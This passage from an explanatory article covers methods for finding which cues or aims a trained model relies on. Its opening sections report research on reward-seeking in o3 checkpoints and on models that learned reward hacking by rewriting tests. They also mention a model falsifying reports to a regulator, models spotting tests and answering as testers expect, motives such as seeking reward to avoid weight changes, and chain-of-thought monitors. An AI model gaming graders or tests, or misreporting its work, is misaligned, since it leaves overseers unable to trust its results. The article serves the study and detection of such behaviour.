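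The effect was similar in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. But after training on either set of documents, the early checkpoint broke promises much less often than it originally had. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general.

### Testing the method on known aims

Nobody knows o3's true aim, so the researchers checked the method on models whose aims they had chosen. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the gaps always favoured the authority that the model had learned to please. For example, in the version that had learned to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points.

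The results for the version trained to please users were less convincing. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader. Training moved the average gap towards users on all four sets of tasks, but on three of them it still slightly favoured the grader. Changes in the gap are therefore easier to trust than its sign in a single model.

A second check used models that had learned *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task properly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks with rewards for passing tests, and both had learned to rewrite the tests. The average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points in Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. It was 15 points in Redwood's version of Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the original.

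Redwood Research had independently noticed that the first model adopted reward hacking more strongly. The documents never mentioned rewriting tests, so the models' greater sensitivity to the grader went beyond the trick they had learned.

Still, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same research, that neither reward hacking nor reward-seeking implies the other. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without representing a grader at all. In an older example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race. In contrast, a reward-seeking model with a careful grader may do every task honestly because honest work earns the most reward, so looking for cheating would miss it.

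### What else could produce the gap?

The documents might change more than the model's beliefs about its authorities. The researchers tried to limit this by describing only what each authority preferred, never how an AI system behaved, and by giving both sides the same amount of text. But they did not broadly compare the models on unrelated prompts before and after this training, and separate tests suggest a side effect. The three versions of gpt-oss-120b followed the authority they had learned to please 67% to 72% of the time before training on the documents, but only 37% to 46% afterwards. They still followed that authority clearly more often than any other, so the training probably weakened the aims that the method was meant to measure without replacing them.

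Later checkpoints might also be better at recalling the documents. All four o3 checkpoints could state the grader's preference when asked, but during coding tasks the later ones mentioned the documents' contents more often, even in reasoning of the same length. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers where the model correctly recalled a preference in its reasoning, and the average grader gap still grew.

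This check is weaker than it sounds, because it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten sets of tasks the researchers added to their original four. The reasoning also mentioned the grader almost exclusively, so the check may have selected answers in which the model was already thinking about how to please the grader. It is also debatable whether greater recall is a confound, since thinking about the grader more often is part of what the researchers mean by reward-seeking.

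The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. The gap grew when they compared answers whose reasoning was similar in length, and also when they used plain percentages. Late in training, the model rated the documents as slightly less realistic, but the drop was similar for every authority. They searched about 80,000 answers and found only one in which a model wondered whether the information about the grader might be false, though the search could not detect unwritten doubts. They also have not tested whether models simply associate coding style more readily with graders than with users or company leaders. They suggest testing this by using Python's official style guide as the opposing authority.

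The result also depends on training the beliefs into the model. When Højmark and colleagues stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt, both the early and the late o3 checkpoints favoured the grader, but the gap did not grow from the early checkpoint to the late one. They argue that a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test and give the answer it predicts the testers want, and they found a few clear examples of this. The late checkpoint was also less responsive to instructions in general.

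These are good reasons to distrust the prompts. The researchers also fault this version for not showing the expected rise in reward-seeking, but that part of the argument is close to circular because much of the evidence for the rise comes from the documents.

### Several aims can produce the same gap

Even a large and reliable grader gap would not identify a single aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several motives that could earn equally high reward in training. A model might want a high reward for the whole attempt at a task, or it might want each action to have the highest possible *return*, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it:

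*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. If the only reward comes at the end and counts in full (γ = 1), every action has the same return as the whole attempt, so the two motives favour the same behaviour. A third possible motive is to influence what AI systems do after training. A model with this motive would seek reward because high-scoring behaviour is more likely to survive.

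Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. Both kinds seek the grader's approval while the grader has power over them, but the second kind has no reason to continue once the grader can no longer affect what happens to it.

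## Which tests separate the cues before deployment?

Højmark and colleagues had to change what models believed about their graders, but designers can separate most cues by choosing suitable test items, such as photographs of cows on beaches. Mucsányi and colleagues describe how to find out which cue a model uses. Designers list the candidate cues, collect test items in which those cues vary independently, and label every item once for each cue. They then calculate the model's accuracy against each set of labels. Accuracy should be high for the cue the model learned and near chance for the others.

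Suppose a classifier learned from pictures of large red circles and small blue squares, and the test contains all eight combinations of shape, colour and size equally often. A large blue circle then counts as a circle by shape, a square by colour and a circle by size. Different rules produce different patterns of scores:

| Rule the model learned | Accuracy by shape | Accuracy by colour | Accuracy by size |
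|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Colour | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Whatever most of the three cues indicate | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour for large objects, shape for small ones | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| A cue not on the list, or guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Because these scores are averages, two different rules can produce the same pattern. A model that followed shape or colour at random, each half the time, would match the fourth row, and only separate scores for large and small objects would distinguish the two rules.

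A test of manageable size can separate many cues. Ten cues with two values each make 1,024 combinations, but if the designers set each cue by an independent coin toss, a 200-item test will have about 100 conflict cases for any given spurious cue. A test of that size could still miss a rule that depends on one particular combination.

### Four kinds of test item

Designers can also remove a cue instead of making it disagree. This gives four kinds of item: matched cases, conflict cases, items without the spurious cue and items without the intended cue. (Park and colleagues used all four in their texture experiments.)

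To see what each kind adds, suppose a model multiplies the intended cue by one weight and the spurious cue by another, then sums the results. A cue counts as 1 if it indicates the right answer, −1 if it indicates the wrong one, and 0 if it is missing. The model answers correctly if the total is positive and guesses if it is zero.

| Weights (intended, spurious) | Matched: correct | Conflict: correct | Spurious cue removed: correct | Intended cue removed: follows the spurious cue |
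|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0 and 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Matched cases confirm that a model can handle the test images, but they don't distinguish these models. Conflict cases show which cue determines the prediction, but that alone can mislead. The last two models both get every conflict case wrong, although one can do the task perfectly well without the spurious cue. The first two both get every conflict case right, but if fog halves the intended cue's contribution in the second model from 0.6 to 0.3, the spurious cue determines the prediction.

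In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) found language models that behave like the third row. They fine-tuned three models with 8 or 9 billion weights on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. In training, the note "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" beside the others. When they moved the high reward to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97% to 100% of 300 questions. Without any notes, models trained this way still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly.

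A developer who tested these models only without the notes would have found nothing wrong, while one who only moved the notes might have concluded that the models could not answer the questions. These models could answer without the notes, so removing the notes from the input would solve most of the problem. That would not have worked in a similar experiment with mathematics questions, where accuracy without the notes was only 32% to 41%, compared with 81% to 87% for models trained with notes that were right half the time. In a separate test, two of the models were told to ignore the notes but still followed the misplaced note on at least 97% of questions.

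### How many conflict cases are enough?

A simple measure of reliance is the share of items in which changing the spurious cue changes the answer. If 50 of 100 answers change, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of 50%, from about 40% to 60%.

Ruling out rare reliance on the spurious cue takes many conflict cases. A model that follows the cue in 1% of them has a probability of 0.99ⁿ of passing *n* cases without a mistake. This probability falls below 5% only when *n* reaches 299.

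| Aim, with 95% confidence | Conflict cases needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate a rate near 50% to within 10 points | 97 |
| Estimate a rate near 50% to within 5 points | 385 |
| Show that the rate is below 3%, if no case fails | 99 |
| Show that the rate is below 1%, if no case fails | 299 |
| Show that the rate is below 0.1%, if no case fails | 2,995 |

A single failure raises the fourth figure from 299 to 473. If only one example in 1,000 is naturally a conflict case, finding 299 means searching about 300,000 examples.

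These figures assume that the cases are independent. Ten photographs, each shown with ten different backgrounds, make 100 test images. But if the model always treats the ten versions of a photograph alike, the test gives only as much information as ten independent cases. An observed rate of 50% would then have a margin of error of about 31 percentage points.

Ordinary mistakes make rare reliance on a cue even harder to rule out. Jia and Wu's comparison models, which had never seen the notes in training, chose the option with the misplaced note 12% to 16% of the time. At a background rate of 12%, measuring the difference between two models to within one percentage point takes about 8,100 cases per model. Testing the same questions with and without the cue reduces that number, because many ordinary mistakes occur in both versions.

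### Checking a list of cues in text

*UNMASK*, published in August 2026, automates much of this work for text classifiers, including the first step of proposing cues. The researchers applied it to BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, both trained to predict whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

A language model read small batches from 5,000 training examples, without their labels, and proposed surface patterns that might be spurious. It also wrote a line of code to detect each pattern, for example by checking whether the second sentence contains a word such as "never" or "not". The researchers removed duplicates and faulty code, which left 172 of the 625 candidates. They then looked for patterns that predicted a label both in one part of the data and in a held-out part. They selected ten, including heavy word overlap between the sentences, which predicts implication,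 and negation in the second sentence, which predicts contradiction.

To see which of these patterns the classifiers relied on, the researchers first looked at natural counterexamples, such as sentence pairs with a negation but no contradiction. A classifier that mislabels these pairs as contradictions more often than it mislabels pairs without a negation may be relying on the negation. All ten patterns passed this screen on both classifiers.

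But natural counterexamples can differ from other texts in many ways, so the last step was to edit the text. A language model rewrote examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model labeled each rewrite without being told the original label. A pattern passed if removing it lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label by at least 3 percentage points on average, with *p* below 0.01. Of the ten patterns, nine passed on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same result for all three training seeds. The average fall was 11 to 15 points for the three versions of word overlap.

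The screen on natural counterexamples was therefore too permissive, at least for RoBERTa. For three of the patterns that BERT used, the effect on RoBERTa was below 3 points.

The evidence is weaker for the one pattern that failed on both classifiers, a word like "always" in the first sentence with one like "never" in the second. Of the ten patterns, it had the strongest association with its label, and the researchers take its failure as evidence that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. But they had only 27 pairs of original and edited texts for this pattern. Removing it lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points, almost as much as the 7.9 points for negation, which passed with 421 pairs. The researchers estimate that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they found, so BERT may well use this pattern.

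As a control, the researchers tried the method on film reviews, where words like "excellent" predict a positive label because they express what the classifier is supposed to detect. None of the 13 patterns they could test passed, and the average effects were below one point. They had expected this, but redundancy could also explain it. The edits had to preserve the review's opinion, so other words of praise probably remained and supported the same answer. Redundancy could also hide a real problem, because if either of two spurious cues is enough for a classifier, removing one at a time changes nothing and both seem harmless.

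### Edits that change more than one thing

When a text contained several of the patterns, the *UNMASK* edits removed them together, so the effect measured for one pattern may partly belong to another. *UNMASK* checked this on a second task, detecting toxic comments. All ten patterns passed when the edits removed them together, but on BERT only nine passed when the edits removed them one at a time. A human reviewer also checked 100 edited texts from the two tasks. The label was still correct in 94 and the pattern was gone in 98. Some of the errors were subtle, such as changing "never" to "rarely".

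A control can remove some of these side effects. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. They erased an object from a photograph, left the things that usually accompany it, and asked whether the object was there. A model that relies on the scene will tend to say yes. Some models say yes too often in general, so Mohammad and Younis also asked about an unrelated object missing from the same edited image. Reliance is the difference between the two error rates. If a model is wrong 45% of the time about the erased object and 10% of the time about the unrelated one, its reliance on the scene is 35 points.

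This subtraction does not remove the effect of any traces the erased object left, because those affect only the first question. The researchers therefore also made placebo edits, which changed two models' answers by about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

A test can separate some cues by swapping them. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) studies language models that compare two responses, each with a short statement about its supposed author or source. The models see every pair twice, with the statements swapped and all other wording the same. If a model's preference changes with the statement, the quality of the responses can't be the reason.

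Reliance on two cues is harder to compare when removing each one takes a different kind of edit. In 2019, Geirhos and others combined the shape of one object with the texture of another and found that convolutional networks usually followed the texture, while people usually followed the shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one cue at a time and reached the opposite conclusion. A standard network kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape.

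The two results could both be right, because the cue that wins a conflict need not be the one that matters more in ordinary images. But shuffling may just do more damage than smoothing. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this by measuring how well a fixed set of hand-designed image features could still separate the categories after each edit. They divided the spread between categories by the spread within them. If this ratio falls from 2 to 1.5, the edit has removed a quarter of the separability. When they compared blurring with distorting the image at similar losses of separability, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that the networks relied more on texture.

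This doesn't settle the question, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with a smoother distortion. In their pilot test, before they matched the losses, four of the five networks already did worse with blurring, so the smoother distortion may explain much of the reversal. Their measure also depends on the features they chose, which may not capture the information a network or a person would use.

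### Unnatural test items

Images that combine two objects can be so strange that nobody recognises either one. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes or textures in images from the 2019 experiment and in their own replacements. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), agreement for the 2019 images was 0.73 on shapes but only 0.29 on textures.

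Convolutional networks also had trouble with the older images. When every possible answer was allowed, their answers matched the shape's category in 4% of images on average and the texture's in 21%, so they usually matched neither. The usual scoring allows only a small set of answers, which raised these figures to 20% and 30%. Shape therefore accounts for 16% of the answers that match either cue when every answer is allowed, and 40% under the usual scoring.

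Reporting only that share also hides how often the model follows either cue. A model that follows shape in 8% of images and texture in 2% gets the same score as one that follows them in 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting sensitivity to each cue separately, with all answers allowed. Their test presents shape and texture in separate images that people can recognise, so it measures how well a model can use each cue alone, but not which one it follows when both are present.

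Designers can also check whether results from artificial items carry over to natural ones. Mohammad and Younis found that reliance measured on 100 edited images predicted which models would report absent objects in unedited photographs, even after accounting for each model's general tendency to say yes. Reliance on pasted words predicted the ranking of nine new models on photographs of objects with misleading handwritten stickers, with a correlation of 0.93.

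They then used reliance to predict a model's error in a new setting:

expected error = ordinary error + reliance × share of misleading items

Suppose one model has an ordinary error of 10% and a reliance of 50 points, while another has 15% and 10 points. The first model has the lower error if the cue misleads in fewer than 12.5% of cases, and the second does if it misleads more often. In tests on two collections of new photographs where most questions were misleading, choosing models by this formula instead of by ordinary error reduced the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8%. It did not help on a third collection, although the researchers had predicted it would. The formula requires an estimate of how often the cue will mislead, which designers may not have before deployment.

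### Cues that nobody listed

All these tests depend on the list of cues. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents seemed to choose between colour and shape until the researchers thought of testing single colour channels. A longer list helps, but it can't be complete. *UNMASK* can propose only patterns that a line of code can detect, which excludes most differences in topic or style. Human annotators had marked mentions of eight social groups in the toxic comments. The patterns *UNMASK* selected covered six of these and missed the words "male" and "female".

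Mucsányi and colleagues suggest altering or removing the intended cue and seeing whether performance drops, which requires no list of spurious cues. If a classifier still recognises most "cow" photographs after the designers have erased the cows, something else in the images must be enough for it to produce that label. The test can't identify what that is, and it works only if the erasure leaves no outline or shadow of a cow. Altering a spurious cue can show whether the classifier relies on it, but only if somebody already suspects that cue. The two tests therefore work well together, because the first shows whether designers need to keep searching for spurious cues.

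This testing has no clear end, though. Mucsányi and colleagues describe repeatedly testing a model for possible shortcuts and adding training examples in which those shortcuts fail. They warn that this does not guarantee an unbiased model, because the new examples can contain shortcuts of their own. For example, if photographs of fish in fishermen's hands have taught a model to look for hands, adding photographs of fish in water may teach it to look for water. A complete list of the cues a model uses would solve the problem, but they know of no general method for producing one.

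### When people disagree about the right answer

A conflict case is useful only if its intended answer is clear. Before the test, the designers have to decide which cue the model should rely on, or they can describe almost any result as a success.

People can disagree about individual items even when the task is clear. *UNMASK* chose the language model that checks its edits by testing it on 1,350 sentence pairs from a dataset whose examples people often label differently. The model matched the majority human label 80.3% of the time. On such items, some answers that appear to rely on a spurious cue may just reflect a reasonable minority opinion.

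Designers can collect several human labels for each item and drop items without a clear majority. Scores on the remaining items are easier to interpret, but they may be too high. People often disagree because the intended cue is weak, and a model that gives the intended cue a weight of 0.6 and the spurious cue 0.4 follows the spurious cue in exactly those cases. Keeping the disputed items and reporting them separately is safer. The report can then compare how often the model and the human annotators choose each answer when the spurious cue changes.

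## Can retraining, internal probes or early checkpoints give earlier warning?

Designers who don't know which cues to test can look for warnings by training more models on the same data, recording which examples a model learns first, measuring its internal activity or reading the reasoning it writes.

### Training models to disagree

D'Amour and colleagues looked for hidden differences by retraining models with different random seeds, so chance determined whether a new model learned a different rule. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) instead trained several models together and penalised them for relying on the same features.

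A model's *input gradient*, calculated for each training image, measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. This is close to the definition of reliance, applied to pixels instead of cues. The penalty for two models is cos²θ, where θ is the angle between their gradients. The penalty is 1 if both models respond to exactly the same changes and 0 if the gradients are perpendicular.

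In the linear model with two cues, the input gradient is the pair of weights, (*a*, *b*). If the cues are identical in training, the models (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit perfectly and are perpendicular, and no third model can be perpendicular to both. If the cues are uncorrelated, only (1, 0) fits. Any model perpendicular to it ignores the intended cue and does no better than always answering 0. The number of mutually perpendicular models that fit is therefore two in the first dataset and one in the second. Teney and colleagues suggest using this number to gauge underspecification, but they leave testing the idea to future work.

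The number is not a count of cues in the ordinary sense, because the models (2, −1) and (1/3, 2/3) also fit identical cues perfectly and are perpendicular, although each mixes both cues. The number also depends on how much error the designers accept. At a correlation of 0.99, a model that uses only the spurious cue has an error of 0.02, which they might or might not accept as a fit.

The main experiment used collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house-number digit, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four indicated the same label. Teney and colleagues then tested the models on four sets of collages, in each of which only one picture was informative:

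| Informative picture | Ordinary training | Best of eight models trained to differ | Model trained for this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| House number | 50.0% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Clothing | about 50% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Vehicle | 50.0% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

Ordinary training produced a model that used only a few pixels of the handwritten digit, one of the four pictures. Between them, the eight models found rules for all four. But the researchers chose the best model for each test by looking at the test results. The experiment therefore shows that training can find alternative rules, but not that designers would know which one to keep.

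When this was the only penalty, the models satisfied it by each relying on one or a few isolated pixels. Teney and colleagues therefore added a second penalty for responding to changes that do not occur in real images. They estimated which changes do occur from unlabelled collages, which came from the training and test sets together and covered all combinations of the four pictures. The method can therefore work without labels for conflict cases, but it still benefits from having them among the unlabelled images. If those images were all matched cases, the cues would always change together, and the data would not show that they can vary separately.

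Results stayed good with up to 24 models, and larger sets picked out finer details of the images. Only four pictures carried information, so a high count can reflect many separate cues or many small details within one cue.

### Why agreement between seeds can mislead

Teney and colleagues also studied a network that looks for tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals. They kept the network fixed and retrained only its final classifier. With ordinary training, accuracy at a new hospital was 68.4%, to within about 0.1 points, whatever the random seed. When they trained 12 classifiers to differ from one another, the best reached 81.6% at the same hospital. Ordinary training had produced the same rule with every seed, although the data allowed others.

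Accuracy on slides from the original hospitals did not show which classifier would do well at the new one. But fewer than 1,000 labelled images from the new hospital were enough to predict the classifiers' accuracy there, with a correlation of 0.999. Training models to differ can therefore make a small amount of new data more useful, because developers can use it to choose between models that really are different.

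If a model's reliance on the spurious cue is *B* + *e*, where *B* is the same for every seed and *e* varies, comparing seeds reveals only *e*.

How much of the reliance is shared depends on what the models have in common. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) examined this in reward models, which learn to score a language model's answers, usually from people's choices between pairs of answers. They trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed. They fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The models in each set of 25 were about equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, for example, accuracy on a summarising task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

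The researchers then used one reward model to pick the best of several answers and the others to score its choice. Reward models built on the same pretrained copy gave the choice much higher scores than those built on a different copy. Two reward models with different pretraining picked different answers out of 16 more than half the time. The gap persisted in larger models. A developer who repeats only the fine-tuning will therefore underestimate how far equally accurate models can differ. Eisenstein and colleagues note that later work on more efficient ways to combine reward models has also varied only the fine-tuning.

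Combining five reward models pretrained with different seeds gave better results than using one, but language models trained on the combined score still exploited flaws that all five shared. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality, and assistants overused formulaic answers. One of the combined scores was the average minus the standard deviation, which lowers the score of an answer on which the models disagree but does not penalize an error that all five make. The five probably shared these errors because they had learned from the same collection of web text and the same examples for each task.

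### Which examples does a model learn first?

Early checkpoints can also give warning. If a spurious cue is easier to learn than the intended one, a model will quickly get the matched cases right and lag behind on the conflict cases. Designers can then look for conflict cases among the training examples that early checkpoints get wrong, without knowing what the cue is.

Yang, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, prove that this works under certain conditions. In the first steps of training, their simple network behaves almost like a linear model. The intended cue's contribution to the output grows in proportion to its squared size times the class's share of the data. For a spurious cue, the share is replaced by

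(*n*ₛₐₘₑ − *n*ₒₜₕₑᵣ)/*n*

Here *n*ₛₐₘₑ is the number of examples in which the cue appears with its usual class, *n*ₒₜₕₑᵣ is the number in which it appears with the other class, and *n* is the total.

Suppose half of 10,000 photographs show cows, and 95% of each class has its usual background. Grass then appears with 4,750 cows and 250 other animals, so the share is 0.45. If the cow itself has a size of 1, its contribution grows at a rate of 0.5. The network's early output for cow photographs depends on the size of the background cue:

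| Size of the background cue | Cow on grass | Cow on the other background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.30 | −1.30 | 3.60 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 |

When the background cue has a large effect on the model's output, the two kinds of cow photograph are easy to tell apart from the output alone, but ordinary variation between photographs could hide a small effect.

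SPARE, a method from Yang and colleagues, clusters the examples of each class by the model's output in the first few passes through the data. In coloured handwritten digits, the output depended almost entirely on colour until about the second pass, so the clusters separated digits in the usual colour from the rest. Among related methods, JTT collects the examples that a partly trained model gets wrong, EIIL divides the data into groups in which a cue seems to relate differently to the label, and GEORGE clusters the model's internal activity at the end of training. According to Yang and colleagues, these methods depend heavily on validation data with group labels, whereas SPARE can work without them.

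None of these methods can find conflict cases if the training data contains none. SPARE would still divide the star-and-moon training images into clusters, but the clusters could not separate matched cases from conflict cases, because every image was matched. A model can also learn an example slowly because the label is wrong or the photograph is blurred, so someone has to look at the flagged examples to find out what they share.

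The methods can also fail when the model learns the spurious cue late. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bias in the Shadows* that early detection assumes shortcuts are easier to learn than the relevant features. Yang and colleagues' proof describes a phase in which the network is nearly linear. A cue that only a non-linear rule can extract, such as an XOR of two inputs, would contribute almost nothing then. The complicated watermark in Marty and colleagues' digits may be a practical example, because networks came to rely on it only when they had a lot of data. In the o3 training run, the grader's influence on the model was much stronger at the late checkpoint than at the early one. Examining only early checkpoints could give false reassurance in such cases.

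Wang and colleagues search the data without using a model, so the question of timing does not arise. They study programs that classify encrypted internet traffic, and rank every field in the data packets by how much information it carries about the label. An expert then judges whether a highly ranked field, such as a timestamp, has any real connection to the label. This method can suggest cues that nobody had thought of, but it does not show which ones a model uses. Because it ranks fields one at a time, it would also miss two fields that predict the label only in combination.

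### What a probe finds

The simplest kind of probe is a *linear probe*. From a model's activity at one layer, recorded as a list of numbers **h**, it estimates the probability that a cue is present as

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + *k*))

The weights **w** and the constant *k* belong to the probe, and the model does not change. An accurate probe shows that a weighted sum can extract the cue from that layer.

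The model may still not rely on the cue, because the next layer can give it a weight of zero. The tumour network did leave information unused, since its internal features supported much better classifiers than the one it had.

A probe is itself a trained classifier, so correlated cues can affect it in the same way. If researchers train a probe for the coin in CoinRun using only levels where the coin lies by the end wall, the probe may learn to detect the wall instead. Held-out levels of the same kind would not expose the mistake. Probing for one of two redundant cues therefore also requires inputs that separate them, although the model does not have to act on those inputs.

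Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, found a clear case of a cue that a probe can decode but the model does not seem to use. They studied OpenVLA, which controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Their copy had been trained with the developers' method on examples of ten tasks in one simulated scene. None of the ten instructions contained a negation, so the correct task was always the one the instruction named.

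The researchers then gave the robot prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". It carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs (79%) and stalled in the rest. With plain instructions, it completed the task 78% of the time. When tasks and starting positions were matched, prohibitions lowered the completion rate by 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 3. The prohibitions may therefore have had a small effect, but the model mostly did whatever task the instruction named.

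A probe inside the model distinguished "not" from a neutral word of the same length with 100% accuracy at layer 4 and 76% at layer 28 (chance is 50%). However, this information did not change the goal the model seemed to represent. A second probe, trained to identify the task, gave the named task a probability of at least 0.73 through layer 28, whether the instruction was to do that task or avoid it.

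Srivastava and Aqlan changed a model's internal activity directly to find out which parts of it affected behaviour. Altering the activity at the words of the instruction in layer 8 made the robot carry out a different task in 12 of 18 runs. Similar changes in layers 12 to 20 redirected none of 158 runs, although the goal was still readable there. One reason is that each later part of the action could still draw on the unaltered instruction. Replacing the activity for every part of the action at layer 24 redirected 15 of 18 runs. Changing the activity where a probe can read a goal therefore does not always change the behaviour.

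Probes may still be useful as alarms, but in another test, access to the model's internal activity gave no detectable advantage. The instruction changed while the robot was moving, and the researchers compared the goal that the probe read with the new instruction. Among runs with the same pair of tasks, the alarm ranked a run that ignored the change above one that followed it 88% of the time. A probe that saw only the camera image and the instruction did so 87% of the time. When the instruction was a prohibition, the internal probe raised the alarm in every run, including the 25 in which the robot did nothing forbidden, so a rule that looked for the word "not" would have done as well.

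### When the intended cue is missing

Failing to find a cue with a probe can be more informative than finding one. A network computes its action from its last hidden layer, so if that layer contains no information about the coin, the coin cannot affect the agent's actions.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs of this in CoinRun while studying another kind of warning. Their agent, trained with the coin at the far right, could ask an expert for help when it was uncertain. It mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, which was the actual difference from training. For the same number of requests, asking at random moments worked better than asking when the agent was uncertain which action to take.

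To find out whether better timing was possible, the researchers trained two systems on levels with misplaced coins to decide when the agent should ask. One saw the screen and the other saw only the activity in the agent's penultimate layer:

| Information available | Asked for help when the coin was on screen | Asked when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| The screen | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's internal activity | 6.1% | 13.4% |

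The system that saw the screen learned to ask when a coin appeared in the middle of the level. The other system mostly asked near ledges, where coins often lay, and its requests did not seem to depend on the coin itself. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal activity probably does not represent the coin.

The agent may have run past the coin because this layer does not represent it, but the evidence is indirect. A system that learns when to ask for help may have relied on ledges because they were a good enough guide, even if the layer contained a faint trace of the coin. A probe trained to detect the coin would be a more direct test, and earlier layers might contain information that the agent later discards. If this layer represents the wall but not the coin, an alarm that depends on it cannot detect when the two have separated.

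Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) draw a much broader conclusion from another failed search, arguing in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that networks do not directly encode goals, because many different sets of weights can implement the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained linear and non-linear probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. With enough networks for a reliable result, the probes did no better than chance.

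The experiment is a good reason not to expect a goal to look the same in every network, but it does not show that the information is missing from the weights. The weights determine everything a network does, so anyone could run one of these networks on a few examples and see which task it performs. In networks with hidden units, part of the difficulty may be that the units can appear in any order. Ten units can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, all giving the same answers but different lists of weights. The result also concerns weights, while most probes read a single network's activity as it responds to inputs.

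### Policies that people can read

Designers can avoid some of these problems by training a model whose rule they can read. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents SYMPOL, which trains a decision tree as the agent. The tree selects each action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the agent's observations, such as whether a particular neighbouring square is empty.

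In one test, the agent had to cross a small grid to a goal without stepping into lava. The goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. SYMPOL solved the task, but its tree showed that it had learned only to avoid lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall. Neither rule involved finding the goal, so the researchers could predict that the agent would fail if the goal moved. When they moved the goal and the lava, it got stuck, as neural-network agents also did. After they retrained it with random positions, its tree included checks on the goal's position, and it solved the new grids.

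Here the warning came before anyone had run a conflict case, but the researchers had chosen an environment designed to produce this failure, so they knew what to look for. Someone reading a tree for an unfamiliar task would have to judge whether each question in it made sense.

A common alternative is to train a neural network first and then train a tree to imitate it, but a readable tree is much less informative if it is only a copy. In the same paper's comparison, the copies' rewards were about 2.5 to 3.4 standard deviations lower than the original networks'. In the grid with the lava, the copies scored about as well as the networks, but that would not show that they followed the same cue, because a tree that imitates a network only on cases where the cues match can use either cue.

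The SYMPOL trees were small enough to study, averaging about 50 nodes (questions and final actions), but they performed worse than neural networks on some physical control tasks. In a spacecraft-landing game, for example, SYMPOL scored −57 on average and a neural network scored 241. Marton (2026) says in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that tree-based models have significant limitations with images and text, so developers can't just replace a large language model with a readable tree.

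### Reading a model's reasoning

A language model's written reasoning can sometimes reveal its aim even in a matched case, where its answer cannot. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that a language model monitoring o3-mini and similar models could detect reward hacking far more effectively when it read their reasoning than when it saw only their actions and outputs. A weaker model, GPT-4o, was capable enough to serve as the monitor.

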